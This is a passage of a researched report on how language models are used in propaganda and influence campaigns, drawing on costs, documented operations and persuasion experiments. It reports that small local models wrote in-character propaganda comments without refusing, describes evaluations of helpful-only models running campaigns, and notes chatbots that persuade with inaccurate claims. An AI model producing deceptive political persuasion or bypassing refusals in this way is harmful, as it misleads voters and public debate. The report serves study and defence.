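Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that the bottleneck for personalised messages is the cost of reaching people, which models do little to reduce. Simon and Altay (2025) restate the case in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluding from the 2024 elections that generative AI did not have the outsized effects predicted and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

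This reply mainly disputes the claim that cheaper output reaches more people, and it works better for false articles that people have to seek out than for comments. Someone who opens a news story to read about electricity prices may also see propaganda in the comments below it without wanting any. Harassment can likewise reach people who don't want to see it. Swarms could also try to get past the attention bottleneck by liking one another's posts, so that a platform's ranking system shows them to more people, but this would still depend on the platform failing to notice.

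Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that effects elsewhere could be larger. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) discuss the risks for Africa, where that evidence is less applicable.

### What a post costs

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates how much a propagandist could save on writing. Its figures for human labour come from press reports on Russian operations, which paid staff between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour to write 5 to 25 posts or comments an hour. A post therefore cost between 6 cents and $1.91, with an expected cost of 44 cents. At 2023 prices, a commercial model could write one for less than a quarter of a cent, and Musser allows up to 2.4 cents for a propagandist who runs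 a model independently.

If nobody checks the output, the model is always cheaper per post. With an average computing cost of 1 cent, each post saves 43 cents, so a propagandist who spends $1,000 on setting up a model recovers the money after about 2,330 posts. Most campaigns that care about quality would have someone review the drafts. Using a model is then cheaper if

(*w* / (*αL*) + *c*) / *p* < *w* / *L*

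Here *w* is the hourly wage and *L* is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, so *w*/*L* is the cost of a human-written post. A person can review drafts *α* times as fast as they can write posts, each draft costs *c* in computing, and a share *p* of the drafts are usable. Dividing by *p* accounts for the drafts the reviewer rejects.

Suppose a human-written post costs 44 cents, reviewing a post is five times as fast as writing one, and generating a draft costs 1 cent. Each draft then costs 9.8 cents to produce and check. If one draft in five is usable, a finished post costs 49 cents, which is more than a human-written one. At one in four, it costs about 39 cents, and at three in four about 13 cents, a saving of 70%. Across a wide range of assumptions, Musser finds that models start to save money when roughly 25% of their drafts are usable, and that a very reliable model could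 cut writing costs by up to 70%.

Models have become much more reliable since 2023, so they probably now meet the lower threshold for short comments. The estimate also leaves out a gain in quality. Human writers who copy text to save time make their accounts easier to find, whereas models can quickly write new text for each comment.

But Musser's calculation covers only writing. Maintaining fake accounts and finding ways to distribute the posts may cost more. If writing takes up a fifth of a campaign's budget, reducing its cost by 70% saves only 14% of the total.

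### A propaganda site before and after

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a real Russian influence operation that switched to using a language model partway through. The operation ran DC Weekly, a website that looked like an American news site. Fake journalists and a steady flow of articles taken from elsewhere made the site look genuine when it published fabricated stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, including the false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

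The researchers downloaded the site's articles before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and analysed 22,889 from April to November. Until 20 September, the site copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the partisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. From then on, the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere the same day. One article included a leftover note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

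Other leftover notes showed that the operators had asked for some articles to be cynical about NATO and the US government, and for some to favour Republicans. The model also scored articles for importance, apparently to help choose which ones to use.

| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Copying with slight edits | Rewriting with a model |
| Main sources | The Gateway Pundit and RT | Fox News and Russian state media |
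| Daily output | 1 (the busier earlier period) | 2.4 times as much |
| Average topic entropy | 0.29 | 0.45 |

Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, so using those months as the baseline would exaggerate the increase. The figure of 2.4 is instead based on the busier period before the fall. Wack and colleagues couldn't rule out that something else changed inside the operation at the time of the switch, and they don't know how much the operation spent.

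The model may have helped the site mainly by widening its choice of material. The site could take a mainstream article, or one in Russian, and turn it into English text with the slant it wanted. Scoring articles automatically may have sped up selection as well. Reduced writing effort also seems an odd explanation for the increase, because copying an article already took almost no work.

Topic entropy measures how evenly an article is spread over different topics. If a fraction *p*ᵢ of an article belongs to topic *i*, its entropy is

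*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

The entropy of each article was calculated across 28 topics, then averaged for each period. An article on a single topic scores 0, and one split equally between two topics scores about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Wack and colleagues interpret the increase in the average as a sign that the site covered a wider range of subjects. But a higher average shows that individual articles mixed more topics, which could happen even if the site as a whole became no more varied. The change in sources is better evidence of greater breadth.

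The site's articles also mentioned guns and crime much more in October than in June, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and Israel. The researchers could not determine whether the operators intended this shift or it was an accidental effect of using the model.

To see whether quality suffered, the researchers showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten drawn at random from each period, and analysed 880 responses. Readers of both sets agreed with the articles' main claims more than people who hadn't read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The operation therefore published more without an obvious loss of quality. The survey doesn't show how many people would have chosen to read the articles, because participants were given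 them.

### Small models on ordinary computers

DC Weekly used a model from a company that could close its account. But anyone who downloads a model can run it without its maker monitoring them. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested whether models small enough to run on a high-end personal computer can write political comments in character.

The test used four models: Qwen3-30B, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 3.2 and the version of Gemini Nano in Google's Chrome browser. Olejnik gave each model eight invented personas, such as an aggressive and sarcastic far-right commenter or an empathetic moderate. The models replied to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They replied first to the original post, then to the comment the poster found most convincing. This produced 11,520 replies, and none of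 the models refused.

Qwen3-30B then scored how well each reply matched its persona in style, tone and political stance. The typical score was a little over 4 out of 5. The choice of persona affected the results more than the model did. Replies became more extreme when the models had to answer a counterargument. Among the far-left and far-right personas, the share of strongly ideological replies rose from 42–64% to 69–85%, depending on the model.

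Olejnik concludes that even small groups can now automate the production of propaganda, from writing to quality control. The models' refusal training did not block any of the requests in the test, which strongly supports part of this claim. The evidence on quality is weaker. No human rated the replies, and the judge was a copy of one of the models under test, so it might have overlooked faults it shared with that model. The models also often missed the target length of about 300 characters. When they replied to the original posts, at most a quarter of any model's replies came within 20% of that target.

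The experiment shows that a small group can produce the text for a campaign cheaply and privately. It does not show that a model can run the campaign, because it did not measure persuasion and the models did not post anything or manage accounts.

### Running a campaign without people

Anthropic uses simulations to test whether its models could run an influence operation autonomously. It uses "helpful-only" models, which are test versions with less training to refuse harmful requests, to measure what a model can do if its refusals fail. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was "well below" the capability needed to do this. The ordinary version refused the tasks.

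The result for a stronger model that September was less reassuring. The helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared saturated, meaning that it had become too easy for scores to show further progress.

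Real people may ignore a message that works on a simulated audience, and a real platform may delete the accounts that send it. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model could run a successful campaign. But because of that score, Anthropic could no longer use this test to show that its strongest models lack the ability, as it had done for Opus 5 less than six weeks earlier. A better test would need harder tasks and some measure of how real people respond, which is difficult to obtain ethically.

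The DC Weekly case suggests that a campaign can benefit from automation long before a model can run all of it. The site's operators used a model for routine rewriting and some of the article selection. After the site was exposed, they quickly set up several similar ones.

### Whether cost was what held campaigns back

Cheaper writing won't change much for a government that could always afford enough writers. Russia is the best-documented example. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, its Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts during the 2016 US election, employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height.

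That is only 2.5 items per person per week, but press reports that Musser collected describe agency operators who wrote at least five tweets an hour. The weekly count probably omits much of what the staff wrote, or writing was a small part of their work. Musser also cites a press estimate that the agency's entire 2014 budget was about $10 million, a modest sum for a large state.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same agency. On Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They cite this as an example of how the cost and slow pace of human work limited such campaigns, though they add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. The figures fit this explanation and that of Simon, Altay and Mercier equally well. If most of the posts reached the same few users, twice as many posts might only have given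 those users more to read.

The need for skilled writing was a clearer constraint, even for a state. Goldstein and colleagues describe the Inside Syria Media Center, a news site run by Russian military intelligence, whose invented journalists plagiarised one another until an editor at another publication noticed. People linked to the Internet Research Agency later hired real freelance journalists instead, some of whom investigated their employer and exposed it. With a model that writes original articles, propagandists no longer need to plagiarise or hire journalists, both of which risk exposure.

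For a sponsor without $10 million, cost was a barrier. Goldstein and colleagues mention a researcher who adapted a freely available model and posted more than 30,000 of its messages on the forum 4chan, which would have taken a person months of full-time work. Companies that sell propaganda as a service can benefit too. An investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios for *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that AI was lowering the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services. Alethea earns money from concern about this threat, but the claim fits Musser's estimates. Even with cheaper text, a new firm would still need accounts that platforms don't delete and an attentive audience.

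## Influence operations that have used language models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network of social media channels, who asked for seven tweets in one prompt. Six of them appeared on X, each from a different account. One drew more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, and another drew 57 views from an account with 827. The report concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. The tweets weren't identical, so the wording may have played some part, but it is unlikely to account for a gap of more than 2,600 to one. The case is a partial test of the argument for concern, which assumes that propaganda reaches more people when it costs less to produce.

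### What models do and what people do

Operators use language models for many kinds of desk work. The examples in the table come from campaigns that OpenAI described in February, June and August 2026.

| Stage | What operators asked a model to do | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Find public information about a dissident, or explain how elections work in Burundi | Chose the targets |
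| Personas | Draw logos for a dozen Telegram channels | Planned how to keep accounts credible and avoid bans |
| Drafting | Write batches of short comments | Chose the themes and removed signs of AI |
| Translation | Turn Russian articles into Argentinian Spanish | Got some of them onto regional news sites |
| Replies | Answer strangers' posts on Substack and invite them to follow a channel | Ran the account that posted the answers |
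| Internal reports | Polish progress updates | Did the work that the updates described |

Operators' instructions to one another show the human work most clearly. In a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, a worker in Pakistan had orders to post 20 times a day from each fake account and to send daily updates. In another campaign, aimed at Africa, a manager sent the writer detailed feedback in Russian. Operators also deleted the long dashes that readers associate with ChatGPT, which left one article on a Ghanaian news site garbled.

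Some of this work is becoming automated. OpenAI reported in June that the Chinese operators who posted about data centres also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to accounts and manage interactions on several platforms.

### The breakout scale

OpenAI rates many campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far a campaign's message spreads. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published the scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020.

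| Category | How far the message travels | Examples from OpenAI's 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays on one platform, in the community where it started | Chinese comments and cartoons about US tariffs |
| Two | It spreads between communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading | – |
| Three | It spreads between communities on several platforms | A fake Russian institute (lower end), the Rybar network (top end) |
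| Four | Mainstream news media carry it | The Argentine and African campaigns (both at the low end) |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | A fake research centre in Latin America, run from Russia |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | – |

The research centre was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

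The scale measures the furthest point a message reaches, not the number of people who see it. An article on one regional news site can put a campaign in Category Four even if few people read it. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but the network is in Category Three because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet repeat its material.

### Four campaigns and their audiences

The operators behind the data-centre comments were probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. They had ChatGPT turn a regional newspaper's report on electricity auctions into comic strips, and add text to stock pictures to suggest that ordinary people were paying for AI. Their work reports show they knew they also needed an audience. One report described a plan for a Facebook operation with believable everyday personas, accounts that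 would respond to one another, paid advertisements and backup accounts. OpenAI doesn't give the number of posts or rate the campaign, but it found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". Category Two seems the best fit, since the posts appeared on several platforms without spreading.

A much larger Chinese effort is called "cyber special operations". OpenAI learned about it from one user with links to Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports. One report mentioned 300 operators in a single province, and others referred to similar teams elsewhere. ChatGPT had refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, but a later report suggested that the operators had gone ahead without it. OpenAI searched for the hashtags in that report and found matching memes on several platforms. No YouTube video had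 more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 accounts in the first few days, so some posts had probably disappeared before OpenAI looked.

Across all its targets, the user's unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. People reporting to their superiors have a reason to exaggerate their success, so the true figure is unlikely to be much higher. The campaign against Takaichi also fits the scale's definition of Category Two, though OpenAI did not rate it.

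This case is a weak test of machine-written text because OpenAI's models wrote none of the posts the company identified. The user said teams had experimented with Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 on their own machines, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

The operators sometimes targeted one person rather than a large audience, and such a campaign can do harm even if nobody else reads the posts. They claimed they had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguing on X and had then filed thousands of complaints about Hui's replies. OpenAI couldn't confirm the complaints, but X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025.

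A Russian campaign that OpenAI described in August 2026 tried to appear respectable by promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The operators used ChatGPT for posts promoting the site on five platforms and for German posts on a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the EU, but it wrote none of the site's content.

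Typical posts got few views. The operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, which helps explain why OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category Three. Some followers may be fake, and real ones don't necessarily read every post.

Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found the fourth campaign without a chatbot company's logs. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) describes 11 websites and 16 social media accounts, very likely run from China, that republished articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Some pictures still carried CGTN's logo. The operators almost certainly used AI to summarise and translate the articles, and translation let them address many more people, in languages including English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. According to EEAS (2026), the European Union's diplomatic service, the network's social media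 accounts showed thousands of followers, but individual posts got little or no interaction. This again resembles Category Two.

### Using other people's audiences

Campaigns reached more people when they got their material into outlets that already had readers. The Russian-origin campaign aimed at Africa had little success on Facebook, where one of its pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. But African news websites published its long articles under the name of Manuel Godsin, supposedly an academic with a Norwegian doctorate. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name but no credible evidence that Godsin exists.

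OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two more campaigns of this kind. In the first, Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They hired local staff who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk reports that these employees seem to have written much of the centre's published material. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and also to create fake leaked documents.

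An Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to polish articles, then pitched them through invented journalists. Real outlets published nearly 100 of them, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026).

When OpenAI compared the efforts these operators described, placing false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than using fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators also claimed that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one of their stories.

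The method is older than language models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* notes that in 2016 Russia used an invented person to place articles in independent news sites, and that in 2024 it secretly funded prominent American influencers. But a model can make the method easier. An editor is more likely to accept a fluent article than a clumsy one, so ChatGPT may have helped the Iranian operators reach more readers by improving their writing. This gain would come from better text rather than more of it, because a campaign would still need someone to publish what it produced.

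### Wider counts

EEAS recorded 540 incidents of foreign manipulation in 2025, involving about 10,500 websites and social media channels. An incident can include many posts. Operators used AI in 147 of the incidents (27%), up from 41 in 2024. That count includes cloned voices, pictures and video as well as text, so it doesn't measure the use of language models alone. EEAS doesn't claim that its figures represent foreign manipulation as a whole. Its analysts cover only some regions and languages, and they found 88% of the recorded content on X, partly because X gives researchers easier access to data than most large platforms do.

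EEAS concludes that much of the AI material was poor and that few real users engaged with it. It cites videos by Storm-1516, a Russia-aligned campaign, as an example of limited engagement. But elsewhere in the report, it puts the reach of Storm-1516's content at between 5,000 and 4 million views. Most of the videos may have drawn few views while a few were widely watched, in which case the general conclusion about low engagement doesn't describe the most important videos.

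Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reached a similar conclusion from nine operations that Graphika and others had already documented. They chose the nine as case studies of AI use, so the sample illustrates how campaigns use AI but can't be used to estimate how many do. The output was typically of poor quality, with bad grammar, stiff artificial presenters and near-identical websites, and it rarely spread beyond the operators' own accounts.

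The main exception was Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 YouTube channels that praised China and had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Researchers counted about 4,500 videos in 2023, so each had roughly 27,000 views on average. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy discount the view count because the videos had few genuine comments. Their suspicion is reasonable, since operators can buy views, but many people watch videos without commenting.

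The US contractor Two Six Technologies trained machine-learning models to find accounts on X that share pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content while hiding who runs them, and compared 2024, 2025 and 2026. In each year it found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country. According to its report, *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, these accounts halved their output over the period. Among pro-Russian accounts, the share of original posts with images more than quadrupled, and the median number of languages rose from two to six. Many accounts posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones went quiet for part of each day, as a person would while sleeping.

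Two Six thinks the operators are probably using AI to improve and translate posts, but it inferred this from the accounts' behaviour. If it is right, the operators used the labour they saved to improve their posts rather than to produce the flood of easily produced text that people had feared.

The change did little for most accounts. A typical one received a single like, share or other response for every three to 50 posts. But each year about 15 pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers averaged 17 to 22 responses per post, though some of those came from other fake accounts.

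Two Six's findings are hard to compare with Graphika's because the samples differ. Graphika examined campaigns that had already been exposed, often through the operators' own mistakes, while Two Six searched for accounts that had lasted. Two Six also excluded disposable accounts and those that post only about another country's politics. Its figures would leave out the accounts posing as Americans and complaining about electricity bills, unless they also posted about China or Russia. The models Two Six used to flag accounts had an average precision of 86% and recall of 83%, so about one in seven flagged accounts didn't belong in the sample, and the models missed about one in six that did.

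### The 2026 US midterms

Several governments ran online campaigns before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In September the New York Times reported that Russia had started new campaigns, some with AI-generated disinformation, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026). *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cites a person familiar with US intelligence who said that Russian actors attacked lawmakers who supported Ukraine. Chinese actors focused on races that mattered for US policy on China, and Iranian actors tried to weaken trust in the electoral system. It wasn't clear whether any of them used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to plan campaigns against the midterms, as others had done elsewhere.

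Researchers tracked how one Storm-1516 video spread. On 20 October, a new X account with few followers posted two videos that falsely accused a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas of misconduct. Fifteen accounts that one researcher identified as bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts began to share their posts. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours. The sequence of posts suggests that the three large accounts brought in most of the viewers, although the total doesn't separate views from before and after they posted.

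The operators probably made the video with AI, so the case is evidence about fake video more than about language models. Still, the campaign depended on other people's followers, as the Rybar tweets did. The reports on the midterm campaigns were written before the vote, so they can't show whether any campaign changed the result.

### Gaps in the record

An AI company sees only what its own users do. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that operators were increasingly using several models, and in one case had used ChatGPT to write prompts for another company's video generator. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them privately, which leaves the makers with no logs. The cyber special operations reports emphasised Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI found it ironic that the data-centre operators had used an American chatbot to attack American AI. If most Chinese teams run models locally,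 the teams that OpenAI catches are exceptions.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. In one case, which Drozdiak summarises, accounts used Claude to write and distribute material for Russian state media, including fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu.

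Successful covert campaigns are the hardest to count. According to NPR, nobody had publicly linked the Latin American campaigns to Russia before OpenAI's report, and OpenAI learned much of what it knows about them from reports the operators wrote with ChatGPT. If the operators had written those reports themselves, OpenAI might never have noticed the furthest-reaching campaign it has disrupted. The evidence of low reach therefore comes disproportionately from campaigns whose operators made mistakes.

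The US government is also making less effort to detect influence operations. Drozdiak reports that the Trump administration dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the intelligence agencies' Foreign Malign Influence Center, arguing that they curtailed free speech. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker cooperation between federal agencies, the states and industry before the midterms.

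Even a complete count of views and shares wouldn't measure a campaign's effect. Someone may share a post because they already agreed with it, while another reader may change their mind without clicking on anything. Darren Linvill, who tracks propaganda campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that "it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever", but that a campaign can reinforce what people already believe.

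## How far machine-written propaganda changes minds

Since 2021, experiments on propaganda have generally found that text written by a language model changes readers' minds. The size of this effect outside a study is harder to establish.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers recruit people, usually through a survey company, and randomly assign them to groups. The treatment group reads a message or talks to a chatbot that argues for a position. The control group reads nothing on the subject or chats about something unrelated. Everyone then rates how much they agree with the position, often on a scale from 0 to 100. In a large study, random assignment makes the groups similar in age, politics and everything else, so a difference between their answers comes from either the treatment or chance.

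If the control group averages 50 and the treatment group 58, the effect is 8 points, but this doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Everyone may have moved 8 points, or one person in ten may have moved 80. Other studies report the share of people who agree. If that share rises from 24% to 32%, the effect is also 8 points, but here it means the message won over a net eight people in every hundred.

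A follow-up survey shows how much of the effect lasts, but the experiment still covers only people who agreed to take part. It can't show how many people would have chosen to read the message, or what they would have heard from the other side before they voted.

### Articles

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared real covert propaganda with versions written by GPT-3. They took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to campaigns from Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised money for the wall on the US–Mexico border. For each subject, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from the original and three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate, then had it write three new articles.

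In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person first rated the main claims of four articles without reading them, as a control, and then read articles on the other two subjects.

| What people read | Share who agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All the GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
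| GPT-3 articles from a prompt in better English | 46.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each subject, from the better prompt | 52.7% |

A little human editing was therefore enough to make GPT-3 about as persuasive as the original writers. The last row overstates how persuasive the model would be in practice, because the researchers picked the best articles after seeing how people had responded to them. A propagandist would have to run a similar survey first or guess which articles would work best.

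This is an early result on an old model, and current models write much better. The large effects are also partly due to the choice of claims. Few people are likely to have known much about Saudi funding for the border wall, and someone who has just read that the money was promised has a reason to agree with the claim. Wack and colleagues found that DC Weekly's articles were about as persuasive after the site began using a model as before.

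Models can also change people's opinions on familiar policies, though these opinions should be harder to shift. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants in total. Messages written by models changed attitudes even on policies that divide Americans, such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons.

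### Conversations

A model can also argue with people one at a time. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what makes a chatbot persuasive, using 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, talked to one of 19 models for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The model had instructions to persuade them to take one side of an issue from a list of 707.

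A conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4o the advantage was 41%. The message, which takes a minute to read, therefore had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

The researchers then measured how much various changes to the chatbot added to its effect, which averaged 9.4 points.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
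| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| A newer GPT-4o of about the same size, with different final training | 3.50 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's opinion, and used its predictions to choose among replies. This let a Llama model with 8 billion weights shift opinions by about 9 points instead of about 6, matching an older version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots and bypass the safeguards of large developers. But they would also need thousands of conversations that record how opinions changed,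 and the second model in the experiment was itself a version of GPT-4o.

The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the person's moral values, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

Overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o got only 62% right when it was told to rely on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. A chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

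The false claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no better at persuading people. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts to invent them. A propagandist therefore doesn't need false claims, but one who pushes a model to be as persuasive as possible will probably spread some anyway.

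### Voters and candidates

Rand also worked on an election study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, which Nature published in December 2025. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, according to Waldron. The larger figure is about four times the effect of advertisements researchers tested during the previous two presidential elections.

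The effects were much larger among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections than among Americans. Chatbots moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points. The effects may have been smaller in the United States because most Americans already had firm opinions about Trump.

The chatbots again persuaded people mainly with facts, since they became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that this happened even though the models had instructions to be factual. They also doubt that the effects would be the same in a real campaign, where people can avoid a chatbot and hear many competing messages. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the participants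 knew the AI would try to persuade them.

### Models against skilled people

How much a chatbot would add to a campaign depends on how persuasive it is compared with people the campaign could hire. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against several kinds of human persuader. The participants, again in the UK, weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

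The models beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. After 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

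The models' advantage came from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

That result matters particularly for social media, where comments are short. If a model whose messages are about 50 words long is no more persuasive than a skilled person, the main benefit of using it to write a campaign's comments is lower cost. The comparison is imperfect, because even the slowed-down models were holding a conversation rather than posting comments.

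Participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

### From opinions to actions

Campaigns often want people to act, such as by signing petitions, donating or voting. In Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, a model and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give Save the Children part of a £1 bonus, a small but real sum. Compared with a control group, people gave 21 pence more after talking to the model and about 7 pence more after talking to a fundraiser.

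Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Relying on facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. It still raised the share who signed by 16.2 points.

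The researchers found no correlation between a chatbot's effects on opinions and on signing, but they compared only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. A more informative result is that opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while signing increased mostly among those who did. This fits Linvill's remark that propaganda can reinforce what people already believe, and a campaign might get its sympathisers to act even if it changes nobody's mind.

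### The dispute over personalised messages

Many warnings about AI and propaganda assume that a message tailored to one person will work better than a general one. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) argues for this on the grounds that tailored messages have worked in a variety of settings and most scholars accept that they can persuade. According to the paper, the main obstacle has been the work of profiling people and writing for each of them, most of which language models could remove.

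Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that messages a model had customised for the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation did help, but only by 0.43 points, about a twentieth of the average effect. They gave the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, trained it on personal data, and used such data to choose its replies. None of these three methods added more than a point.

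Tailoring can help only if different messages persuade different people, and researchers disagree about how often they do. People also state their objections while talking to a chatbot, which can then answer them without a profile. This may be why the extra data added so little. A social media post can't respond to objections as they come up, but Argyle and colleagues' result suggests that tailoring it wouldn't help much either.

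### What carries over to real readers

To persuade people, a message has to reach them and then be accepted, but nearly all these experiments measure only acceptance. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to account for both steps. In two experiments with 10,417 people, Anthropic's Claude models were about as persuasive as videos made by human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand, because few voters can be convinced to talk to a political chatbot.

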